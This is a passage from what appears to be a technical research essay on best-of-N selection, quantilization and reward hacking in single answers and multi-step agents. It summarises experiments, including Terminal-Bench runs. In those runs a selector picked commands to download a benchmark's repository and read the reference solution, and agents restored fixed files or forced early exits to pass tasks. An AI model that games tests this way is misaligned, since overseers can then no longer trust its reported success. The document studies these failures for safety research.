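A joint quantilizer treats the two numbers as one choice and picks at random from the best eighth of all pairs, which are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Separate quantilizers pick each number at random from between 0.875 and 1. Suppose all the hidden cost comes from pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.875. Such pairs make up 1/64 of the base distribution. The joint quantilizer picks one of them an eighth of the time, so its expected cost is eight times the base cost. The separate quantilizers always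 pick one, so their expected cost is 64 times the base cost.

The separate quantilizers also earn more, 1.875 on average against 1.67 for the joint one, but only because they select harder. To bring their combined ceiling back to 8, each would have to use the top 35% of its own game, and they would then earn 1.65.

If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each game, it doesn't multiply across games. Each game's expected harm is at most eight times its base value, so the expected total is also at most eight times its base value, even over a million independent games. For example, when a trading system sometimes pays a needless fee, the fees add up, but no combination of trades makes them worse.

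Taylor warns against assuming that costs are additive and gives an example in which they are not. Every minute, an AI buys or sells one share of Google, and the base distribution gives each option a probability of one half. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1. After a million bits, it runs them as a program. If the trades spell out the source code of a dangerous AI, the computer starts it. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, so someone who assumed additive costs would conclude that the system was at most twice as costly as random trading.

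But Taylor adds that independent quantilization would not lead to this outcome. With $q$ = 1/2, the quantilizer always makes the trade with the higher expected value. The resulting sequence has the full density ratio of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, so selection is extremely strong. But the ranking of individual trades does not favour the bit that the dangerous program needs next. To write the program on purpose, the system would have to choose each trade for its effect on the finished file, which requires a long horizon.

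A short-horizon selector can cause a disaster that takes many steps, even if neither the agent nor the scorer plans it, as long as each step scores well on its own. Suppose an agent silences a warning on 10% of its turns, and the scorer always ranks candidates that do so highest because their output looks cleaner. Best-of-8 raises the rate to 57%. Over 50 turns, the average number of silenced warnings rises from 5 to 28, which is within the eightfold limit for additive costs. But if the system fails once 25 warnings are silenced, the probability of failure rises from about one in a trillion to 87%.

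### Counting visits to states

Independent games don't capture how an agent's action changes the situation in which it acts next. Even if selection makes each action at most eight times as likely, the agent may reach some situations far more than eight times as often.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to this setting. Kosoy uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later steps counting for less, and let $\sigma$ be the base policy. The *quantilal* policy maximizes

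$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim Z_\pi}[R(s)] - \eta\,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)},$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\eta$ sets the importance of the hidden cost.

The second term comes from Taylor's cost theorem, with states in place of actions. Suppose each state has an unknown penalty of zero or more, and the base policy's average penalty is at most 1. In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the state whose visits have increased by the largest factor, and the expected penalty equals that factor. The quantilal policy therefore increases its visits to a state only as far as the extra reward justifies the worst-case penalty.

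In the example with the warnings, this works if the state includes the number of warnings that are off. The base policy almost never reaches a state with 25 off, so a policy that often does would have an enormous ratio. The limit therefore applies directly to the combination of steps, even though no single step is unusual. It can also cover the share trader if the state includes the recorded file.

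But Kosoy's version comes closer to the original constraint as the state includes more. Bhandari and colleagues define an agent's state as its instructions and all its past actions and observations. Only one history leads to each such state, so limiting visits to a state limits the density ratio of that history. Kosoy's version is less strict than a ceiling on whole runs only when different histories can lead to the same state, and it then misses any harm that depends on how the agent reached that state.

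Kosoy also shows that a quantilal policy is not fundamentally harder to compute than an ordinary optimal one when there are few enough states to list, but an agent with a terminal has far too many states for this result to apply.

Experiments in five environments in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) suggest that penalizing changes in how often an agent visits states and takes actions there prevents reward hacking better than penalizing changes in its choice of action alone. In a simulation of glucose monitoring, policies with similar action probabilities led to very different glucose levels in patients.

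However, limiting visits doesn't always leave room for improvement. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests a similar penalty in gridworlds. For each gridworld, the experimenters trained a safe policy, a hacking policy and an ideal policy that used the true reward. They then checked whether any penalty size would rank the ideal policy above the other two. In many cases none did, because a penalty large enough to rule out the hack also ruled out the improvement.

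### Selecting, retraining and selecting again

Selection can also accumulate between tasks. A developer can train a model to imitate its own best-of-N outputs, apply best-of-N to the new model and repeat. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that two ideal rounds equal best-of-$N^2$ on the original model, and $K$ rounds equal best-of-$N^K$.

One round of best-of-N sampling produces an output at or below percentile $v$ of the original model with probability $v^N$. The best of N draws from the resulting distribution is at or below that percentile with probability $(v^N)^N = v^{N^2}$, and each further round multiplies the exponent by N again.

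Twenty rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to one round of best-of-1,048,576. Each round at most doubles the probability of any output. But if one output in a million is harmful and the scorer ranks it above everything else, the model produces it 65% of the time after twenty rounds.

Sessa and colleagues repeat selection deliberately, because a large N takes a lot of compute and is hard to imitate accurately. Their method repeatedly trains the model towards the best-of-2 version of a recent copy of itself. They also warn that a very large N over-optimizes the reward model. Repeated best-of-2 is exactly equivalent to best-of-N with a larger N only if the model imitates the selected outputs perfectly each time, which real training does not achieve.

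Repeated selection can happen without anyone planning it. Image generators such as Midjourney offer users four images for each prompt. Users pick their favourites, some of these end up in public datasets, and later models train on them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models this loop mathematically, with people choosing among K images at random but favouring those they like more. Each round multiplies an image's probability by less than K, but if each new model trains only on chosen images, the average reward still converges to the maximum and the variety of rewards disappears.

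Ferbach and colleagues prove that when each round of training includes original data, a KL divergence between the original distribution and the model stays bounded. The density ratio also stays bounded if the share of chosen images is low enough. Suppose a fifth of the training data consists of images that people chose from sets of four, and the rest comes from the original distribution. If the ratio is at most $M$ in one round, it is at most $0.8 + 0.2 \times 4M$ in the next, so a bound that starts at 1 never rises above 4. If chosen images make up a quarter or more of the data, this calculation no longer gives a fixed bound.

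Another option is to keep N fixed and train the model to do well after best-of-N selection. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that such a model learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, and takes more risks when N is larger. N then measures only the last step, because training has already changed the base model.

In all these cases, the horizon can stay as short as before. The outputs are still single answers or images, and the scorer still rates each one separately.

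With agents, retraining could also lengthen the horizon. Bhandari and colleagues describe turn-level selection as an approximation to one-step policy improvement, which chooses each action as if the unselected model will take over afterwards. Suppose honest work scores 0.5, and a two-step hack scores 1 if completed and 0 if abandoned halfway. If the base model takes the second step only 10% of the time, this selector values the first step at 0.1 and rejects it. One ideal round of best-of-8 and retraining raises the chance of the second step to 57%, so the first step is then valued at 0.57, more than honest work. But the same round makes the first step extremely rare, so the hack would need several more rounds to become common, and real training might eliminate it.

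### What an agent gains by looking

An agent with a terminal also differs from a model that writes one answer because it sees the results of its actions. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd worked out a limit on what this can add. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare open-loop controllers, which act without observing the system, with closed-loop controllers, which observe it first. They measure success by the reduction in the system's entropy, which is the uncertainty about its state in bits. Their theorem is

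$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C),$$

where $I(X;C)$ is the information that the controller's action $C$ carries about the initial state $X$. Each observed bit thus removes at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what a blind controller could remove.

If a system is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone cannot reduce the uncertainty without looking. If the controller looks first and flips only a 1, the result is always 0, so one bit of observation has removed one bit of uncertainty.

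The proof uses an idea that Touchette and Lloyd explain in more detail in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. A controller that observes the system is like a collection of blind controllers, each acting only on the states that lead to its action. None of them can remove more entropy than $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$, the most a blind controller can remove from any starting distribution. The only other contribution is $I(X;C)$, the information used to divide up the states.

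This theorem covers one action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes that physicists have obtained analogous results for repeated feedback. *On the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) derives a minimum rate at which a controller must receive information from a noisy system to hold it in a target steady state. An agent that reads 50 command outputs has 50 opportunities to gain information, so a long task increases what it can control even if N is 1.

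Alignment researcher John Wentworth asked how much more optimization a controller can achieve by observing one more bit. He measured optimization by how much information the outcome carries about a randomly assigned goal, or roughly how many different outcomes the controller can bring about on purpose. He initially conjectured that each observed bit adds at most one bit of optimization.

Wentworth then found a counterexample, with help from commenters. Suppose a channel can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender also supplies a random 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds once in $2^{50}$ attempts and achieves about a billionth of a bit on average, while one who has seen it achieves about a million bits. Observing 50 bits therefore adds about a million, which disproves the conjecture. Wentworth left open how much observing a single bit can add at most.

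This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. Their blind controller gets the most favourable starting distribution, which can be one where the password is fixed and matches what the controller enters. The power of an open lock therefore counts towards $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$, whereas Wentworth's blind sender has to guess the password.

Feedback from the environment can make an agent's runs more harmful without making selection stronger. Choosing the best of eight complete runs makes any given run at most eight times as likely as under the base model, however much the agent observes. This is because the same actions produce the same command outputs with or without selection, so the outputs' probabilities cancel in the density ratio. But the eightfold limit applies to a run's probability, not to the harm it can do. If 2% of an agent's runs find a stored password and misuse it, best-of-8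 could raise this to about 15%. That takes less than three bits of selection, but the password might give access to an entire company's network.

### Where weak and short-sighted come apart

Choosing the best of eight short answers combines weak selection with a short horizon because there is only one small choice and nothing comes after it. On a long task, a developer with a fixed N has to give up either the weak selection or the short horizon. If the developer scores complete runs, selection stays weak, but early actions get credit for later results. Scoring one action at a time can keep the scorer's horizon short, but the strength of selection then multiplies with every turn.

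| Selection | Maximum density ratio | Do later results count? |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 single answers | 8 | No |
| Best of 8 complete runs | 8 | Yes |
| Best of 8 at each of 50 turns, rated on the action's immediate result | 8⁵⁰ | No |
| Best of 8 at each of 50 turns, rated on progress towards the goal | 8⁵⁰ | Yes |
| 20 rounds of best-of-2 and retraining on single answers | About 1 million | No |

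The fourth row is the most worrying, because the selection is strong enough to assemble a scheme from unlikely steps and the scorer may have a reason to prefer each of them. It is also the closest to what Bhandari and colleagues did, who had their selector judge progress on the task. The third row has the same ceiling, but a scheme gets through only if each step looks good immediately. This rules out deliberate plans like the share trader's program, but not an accumulation like the silenced warnings.

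The second row has the opposite risk. The scorer may rate a twenty-step hack far above the alternatives, and the eightfold ceiling then helps only if the base model rarely attempts that hack.

A developer can limit both strength and horizon by selecting at only a few turns. Best-of-8 at two of the 50 turns has a ceiling of 64, and the horizon stays short if a reviewer judges those two actions without waiting for their results. Selecting so rarely gives up most of the improvement that selecting at every turn could bring, so it makes sense mainly for the few actions that are hard to undo.

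## Whether harder selection of a single output causes hacking

With single answers, a developer can raise N without changing the horizon. Whether there are two candidates or 8,192, the scorer rates one answer at a time and no further step follows the choice. Experiments since 2022 show that raising N often does harm, so a short horizon isn't enough for safety, though the amount of harm depends heavily on the scorer.

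### Overoptimization curves

Measuring true quality would require people to rate thousands of selected answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead treated the ratings of one reward model, the "gold standard", as the truth. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on those ratings and optimized answers for the proxy's score. Both scores rose at first, but with further optimization the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising, which is what *overoptimization* means.

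Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. A small shift in the distribution changes the average score in proportion to its size, but its KL divergence grows with the square, so taking the root makes the start of the curve nearly straight. The gain in gold score from best-of-N followed

$$d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and the gain from reinforcement learning followed

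$$d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it.

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 for best-of-N. The gain then peaks at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 draws. It falls to zero at $d = 4$, or 16 nats, which takes about 24 million draws. Whatever the constants, the gain reaches zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of N, the decline can stretch over a very wide range of N.

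Best-of-N improved the answers, and then made them worse, at a lower KL divergence than reinforcement learning did. But the relation between proxy score and gold score was similar for both, so a given rise in the proxy score came with about the same real improvement and exploitation with either method.

This makes comparisons in nats, including LawrenceC's point about sentences 30 nats out, less informative than they look, because some of reinforcement learning's distance from the base model seems to come from changes that hardly affect the score. It also suggests that best-of-N has no special protection against hacking if N is large enough to reach the same proxy score as reinforcement learning.

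Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence from the base model but did not measurably improve the gold score. Larger base models gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. In this setup, the size of the base model had little effect on how far optimization could go before it did harm.

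The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that have no separate scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It used GPT-4's comparisons to measure true quality, and the curve fitted them with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence.

### Larger N with newer models

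Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 answers to each question with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. They then repeatedly drew 8,192 answers from this pool and selected the one that a reward model scored highest. They tested four reward models on school mathematics (GSM8K), the mathematics and chemistry questions of a general knowledge test (MMLU) and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single randomly drawn answer.

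| Scorer | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

N is the same in every cell, so selection is limited to 13 bits throughout, which is far more than most developers use. Accuracy fell only with the smallest scorer, and on MMLU the drop barely exceeded the margin of error. With a decent scorer, this much selection still did much more good than harm.

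The loss of accuracy can also be severe. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) raised N from 1 to 512 with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and the same OASST scorer. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks from outside mathematics. Yu and colleagues think the scorer failed worst on problems much harder than those it was trained on. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell with two newer reward models, which have 0.6 and 1 billion parameters.

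A stronger scorer doesn't always prevent the decline. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) paired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a recent reward model of the same size and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with N from 2 to 48 (at most 5.6 bits of selection). As N increased, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising.

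However, the fall was from a peak well above the starting point. In Lin and Zhang's main comparison, best-of-64 answered 52.5% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, against 44.1% for a single draw. Papers on this subject often call any decline after the peak "reward hacking", even when the user is still better off with selection than without it.

Harder selection can even make outputs safer, if the scorer gives harmful ones lower scores. Lin and Zhang tested an attack in which someone writes the beginning of a compliant reply to a harmful request and lets the model continue. The attack succeeded 54.0% of the time with a single draw and 34.3% with best-of-64. With a smaller base model and a weaker scorer, the success rate fell only from 67.8% to 65.9%.

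In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) tested best-of-N with a scorer whose flaw they had built in. They generated 60,000 answers to one request with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and made the scorer accurate except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher score meant lower true quality. As N grew, true quality rose and then collapsed. If the faulty region is the top 5%, the scorer judges 95% of the base model's answers correctly, but best-of-N selects from the faulty region 56% of the time with 16 draws and 92% with 50.

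A more realistic version of the experiment used very small proxies of 44 million parameters. Each proxy was trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were corrupted. Several proxies produced the same rise and fall. When a proxy's scores conflicted with the larger model's throughout, not selecting at all worked best.

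These experiments are better evidence about selection strength than comparisons between best-of-N and trained agents are, because only N varies within each curve. They show that stronger selection of single outputs can lower true quality, so a short horizon doesn't prevent reward hacking in this broad sense.

### Why a few bits can do harm

Even five or six bits of selection could ruin an answer if the scorer's errors are concentrated in the outputs that selection makes more likely.

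Let $w$ be an output's density ratio and $e$ the scorer's error on it, meaning its score minus its true quality. The scored gain from selection then exceeds the true gain by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[(w-1)(e-\bar e)\right],$$

where $\bar e$ is the average error under the base model. An error that is the same for every output cancels, because it doesn't affect the ranking. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this gap is at most

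$$\sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[(w-1)^2\right].$$

Here $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the errors over the base model's outputs, and $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, is another measure of how far selection moves the distribution. Bakshi and Bose (2026) prove this bound in *Goodhart in the Planner*, a paper on robot planning, and show that no smaller bound holds in general. The gap equals the bound when the scorer overrates each output in proportion to $w-1$, the extra weight that selection gives it.

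For best-of-N with continuous scores, an output at percentile $v$ has the density ratio $Nv^{N-1}$, so

$$\chi^2 = \int_0^1 N^2v^{2N-2}\,dv - 1 = \frac{N^2}{2N-1} - 1.$$

The chi-squared divergence of best-of-N sampling from the base policy is roughly N/2 for large N, whereas the KL divergence is roughly $\ln N$. The square root of the chi-squared divergence is 2.7 for 16 draws and 11.3 for 256.

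The possible gain from selection grows much more slowly. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of N is on average at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean. The table compares this bound with the largest possible contribution from errors, in multiples of $\sigma_e$. The last column gives the corresponding limit, $\sigma_e\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, for errors whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_e$.

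| N | Bits (log₂ N) | Scored gain, at most | Error, worst case | Error with normal-like tails, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 256 | 8 | 3.3 | 11.3 | 3.0 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 4.1 | 45.2 | 3.8 |

Suppose the errors have half the spread of the scores. Choosing the best of 256 draws raises the score by at most 3.3 standard deviations, but the chosen output's score may include up to 5.6 standard deviations of error. In the worst case, true quality therefore falls by at least 2.3 standard deviations, with only eight bits of selection.

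Bakshi and Bose themselves give a higher figure for choosing the single best of N plans, $\sqrt{N-1}$, which is about 3.9 for N = 16 and 16 for N = 256. They treat the N candidates as fixed and put all the weight on one. The lower figures average over the candidates that the base model might draw, which is the right way to measure how far best-of-N departs from the base model.

The worst case requires a scorer that is nearly right about most outputs and badly wrong about roughly the top 1/N. Khalaf and colleagues deliberately built a mild version. Ordinary scorers may come close to it by accident, because people train them on typical answers and the highest scores out of hundreds tend to go to unusual ones.

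### How rare the good answers are

The guarantee that Huang and colleagues prove for best-of-N uses the same two quantities as their general limit: the scorer's root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ and the *coverage* coefficient $C$, which is large when good answers are rare. If quality runs from 0 to 1, best-of-N falls short of an ideal policy by at most about

$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N},$$

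leaving out constant factors and a logarithm. The first term shrinks as N grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because a larger sample contains more opportunities for error. It comes from the same inequality as before. Since $w$ is never more than N and averages 1, the average of $w^2$ is at most N.

The two terms are equal when N is $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$. With $C = 10$, this gives 100 draws for an error of 0.01 and about 22 for an error of 0.1. To choose a safe N, a developer therefore has to know how accurate the scorer is and how often the base model succeeds, and both vary between requests. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the loss does grow in proportion to the second term, $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, up to logarithmic factors.

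*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives a different bound, which stays finite however large N becomes. The two results are compatible because this bound uses the scorer's largest error on any output instead of its average error. The bound also multiplies that error by a factor that includes $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the base model's total probability for the outputs with the highest possible score. If $p$ is one in a million, $1/\sqrt{p}$ is 1,000, and the bound is useless unless the scorer is almost perfect on every output. For long answers, $p$ is usually far smaller.

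### Heavy-tailed errors

The theorem by Kwa and colleagues about heavy-tailed errors concerns policies limited only in their KL divergence. It doesn't cover best-of-N with a fixed N, because best-of-N can raise an output's probability at most N-fold, which rules out the policies the theorem describes.

Heavy-tailed errors can still make best-of-N fail as N grows. If true quality and the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, half of every increase in the winning score is an increase in true quality. True quality then rises by 1.2 standard deviations with 16 draws and by 2.0 with 256, and it keeps rising with more draws. This agrees with the other half of Kwa and colleagues' result, that with light-tailed errors, loosening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit.

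Now suppose the errors follow a power law. The largest of N errors grows like a power of N, while the highest true quality grows only like $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. For very large N, the winner is almost always the output with the largest error. Since errors are independent of quality, that output is on average no better than a single draw, even if the developer sampled millions. Quality falls below that of a single draw only if bad outputs tend to have large errors, as they did in the experiment that Khalaf and colleagues built.

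### Remedies that weaken selection

If harder selection does the damage, the obvious remedy is to stop at the right N. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the value at which drawing one more candidate no longer changes average true quality. With $r(v)$ for the true quality of outputs at score percentile $v$, this is where

$$\int_0^1 r(v)\,(1+N\ln v)\,v^{N-1}\,dv = 0.$$

The bracket is positive for percentiles above $e^{-1/N}$ and negative below. At N = 16, increasing N further makes outputs above the 94th percentile more likely and all others less likely. This helps as long as the outputs above that threshold are better, on the weighted average, than those below it.

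As N grows, the true quality of the output that best-of-N selects can change direction more than once. Khalaf and colleagues state that it changes direction at most once for any bounded measure of true quality, which would make the stopping point easy to find, but there are counterexamples. Suppose outputs are good up to the 90th percentile of score, bad from there to the 99.9th, good again to the 99.999th, and bad above that. Best-of-N then returns a good output 90% of the time with one draw, 9% with 100, 90% with 10,000 and almost never with a million. The claim does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, which is plausible for many scorers.

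HedgeTune also needs true ratings for a sample of outputs. People or an expensive model can supply these once, but the resulting N is an average over the sample and may be wrong for a particular request.

Soft best-of-N weakens selection without reducing N. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, a temperature setting moves it smoothly between a random choice and ordinary best-of-N. If each candidate's chance is proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where its score $r$ lies between 0 and $R$, the density ratio is at most

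$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)e^{-\beta R}}.$$

Aminian and colleagues use the logarithm of this expression as a bound on the KL divergence. With $\beta R = 2$, the expression equals 7.2 for 256 draws and never exceeds 7.4, so further draws hardly strengthen selection. In an experiment with a one-billion-parameter model and prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, they found that ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N when the scorer was weak, and that softening reduced the loss. In Khalaf and colleagues' constructed case, with a fault in the top 5%, the best temperature gave about 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-N from about 50 draws on.

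Huang and colleagues weaken selection in a way that fits the chi-squared bound. Their algorithm multiplies an output's base probability by an amount proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and drops outputs below the cutoff. This weighting achieves the best trade-off between score and chi-squared divergence. Bakshi and Bose prove that a rule of this form, at the right setting, has the largest guaranteed gain when the designers know only the spread of the errors. If the errors are spread as widely as the scores, no selection rule can guarantee any gain.

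With the weak OASST scorer on GSM8K, the algorithm turned the loss of 5.6% into a gain of 0.9%. With the strongest scorer it gained 12.4%, slightly less than ordinary best-of-N's 13.1%. Weakening selection therefore helped with the poor scorer and made little difference with the good one. The comparison favours the new algorithm a little, because Huang and colleagues used its best setting for each task but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

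### Remedies that change the scorer

Yu and colleagues changed the score but kept selection equally strong. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the base model's typical answers to GSM8K questions. The network predicts less accurately on unfamiliar answers, and the method subtracts this prediction error from each answer's score before choosing the highest. They call this *caution*, a form of pessimism, which means assuming the worst about outputs that the scorer can't judge reliably.

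| Accuracy at N = 512 | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

Every row selects one answer out of 512, so the N-fold ceiling is the same in each, and the usual KL formula gives the same value. Accuracy on BigBench-Hard still differs by a factor of 13. Selection strength can't explain that difference, so it must come from what the scorer ranks first.

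The method's accuracy depends on how it measures familiarity. When the small network predicted the features of a randomly initialized network, the best accuracy at N = 512 on GSM8K was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% when it predicted the reward model's own features. On the two harder sets, using the reward model reduced accuracy, and choosing the most familiar answer without it worked best.

Lin and Zhang's method differs more from best-of-N. It finds points in an answer where the base model is very uncertain about the next token and inserts a token chosen using the reward model's gradient. The base model then continues from that token, and the method keeps the best of a few versions of the passage. On MMLU-Pro, its accuracy kept rising as the number of versions per passage increased to eight, over a range of computing time where best-of-N's accuracy had started to fall.

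The method inserts tokens regardless of how likely the base model was to write them, so the N-fold ceiling doesn't apply. If distance from the base model were harmful in itself, this should have made the results worse. Lin and Zhang attribute the good result to the small number of candidates, which keeps the search away from extreme scores, and the reward did level off instead of climbing. They didn't measure KL divergence, so we can't tell from this result whether their selection was weaker or just better targeted.

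The damage therefore depends on both the strength of selection and the quality of the scorer. Weakening selection reduces the damage a bad scorer does, and improving the scorer removes much of it at the same strength. A low N is most useful when the developer doesn't know how good the scorer is, as is often the case.

### Bad answers and deliberate cheating

Most of the "reward hacking" in these experiments is loss of quality. In a GSM8K example from Yu and colleagues, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The problem is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 100 pounds. The answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 gives a long and orderly explanation but halves David's amount instead of Sarah's and arrives at 50. With caution, this answer dropped to 996th place.

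The model made a mistake in that answer without trying to deceive the reward model, which gave it a high score because of how it was written. The draft that looks up three medians, however, gets full marks by avoiding the task. Gao, Khalaf, Huang, Yu and their colleagues measured gold scores or accuracy, which don't distinguish mistakes from cheating. Their curves show that the highest-scoring answers can get worse as N grows, but don't give a rate at which cheating increases.

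Average quality can improve while cheating becomes more common. Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time, makes mistakes 39% of the time and cheats 1% of the time. If the scorer ranks cheating first, correct answers second and mistakes last, best-of-N returns a correct answer with probability $0.99^N - 0.39^N$.

| N | Correct | Cheating | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% | 39% |
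| 5 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| 16 | 85% | 15% | almost 0% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | almost 0% |

Accuracy peaks at five draws, so a method that maximizes average quality would stop there, with cheating at five times its original rate. That is worthwhile if cheating does no more harm than an ordinary mistake. But if one cheat in a hundred does serious damage, the N that maximizes accuracy is the wrong choice, and the designers would have to weight that damage separately in the measure of true quality.

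Caution might fail against cheating for a related reason. The small network learns what is typical from the base model's own answers, so a cheating answer may look unfamiliar and lose points if the model seldom cheats. If the model cheats often, such answers are typical and the penalty for them is small. Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to safety tasks, but they tested only reasoning problems.

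## What happens when selection is used inside multi-step tasks

A scorer's mistake can affect more than one answer in a long task, because the chosen action changes what the agent can do next and the scorer may repeat the same mistake many times. Researchers have tested selection in long tasks by choosing an agent's next command, a finished program, a robot's next movement or a new version of the agent itself. The results range from almost no hacking to a case where the search kept a program that had memorized its tests.

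### Choosing commands before they run

Bhandari and colleagues tested turn-level best-of-N on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with four attempts per task in each setting. Either Qwen3.6-35B or the much larger K2-Horizon-375B proposed the commands. A stronger model, either Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, chose among the commands without access to the reasoning behind them.

With eight candidates, selection raised Qwen's success rate from 47.5% to 55.2% and K2-Horizon's from 73.3% to 76.7%. It also roughly halved the number of turns, because the selectors avoided commands that had just failed and preferred ones that did several things at once.

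The selectors also favoured commands that install packages, which raised the suspicion that some agents were fetching answers from outside. In their check of the 2,300 successful attempts, Bhandari and colleagues also counted such answers as hacks.

| | Successful attempts | Hacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 430 | 4 | 0.9% |
| Best of 4 at each turn | 931 | 9 | 1.0% |
| Best of 8 at each turn | 939 | 4 | 0.4% |

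The two settings with selection together had 13 hacks in 1,870 successes, or 0.7%. If a hack takes one command and the selector always prefers it, best-of-8 could raise a rate of 0.9% to about 7%. No such increase occurred, so the selectors did not systematically favour hacks. Smaller effects are hard to rule out with so few cases. If the attempts are independent, a rough 95% interval for the effect of selection runs from cutting the rate by three-quarters to slightly more than doubling it.

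Most of the hacks were short. In three attempts to repair a security flaw, the agent restored the corrected file from the project's version history. In three attempts to fix a crash, it made the program exit before reaching the code that crashed.

In one case the selector itself chose the shortcut. At turn 21 of the mteb-retrieve task, it picked a command that tried to reach the benchmark's public repository. Its reasoning was that the source code probably defined the expected answer. Over the next turns it picked commands that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution. Bhandari and colleagues think a selector that rates actions only by progress can favour such shortcuts when a task is ambiguous.

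This was a multi-step hack, since reaching the repository achieves nothing until the agent reads the solution. The selector judged each command in advance, much like the overseer in MONA, but it had instructions to look for progress and none to object to shortcuts. Judging in advance stops a scorer from rewarding a scheme merely because it worked, but it doesn't help if the scorer recognizes the scheme and still scores it highly.

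In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) independently tested the same method and found that its benefit depends heavily on the selector. Their agent used TMAX-9B, a small model trained for terminal tasks, and succeeded in 50.0% of attempts on TerminalBench-Lite without selection.

| Who selects the command | Best of 4 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| TMAX-9B, from a list | 49.3% | 51.0% |
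| TMAX-9B, comparing pairs | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from a list | 64.6% | 68.0% |

These figures measure success, not hacking. But doubling N added at most 3.4 points, while replacing the selector added up to 17, even though every selector had the same ceiling on selection strength per turn. Kang and colleagues had another model review the trained selector's clear mistakes, about two-thirds of which came from misjudging what a command would do or whether it could run. A selector with access to the commands' results would avoid many of these mistakes, but it would also reward whatever produces good-looking results.

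### Choosing programs by their test results

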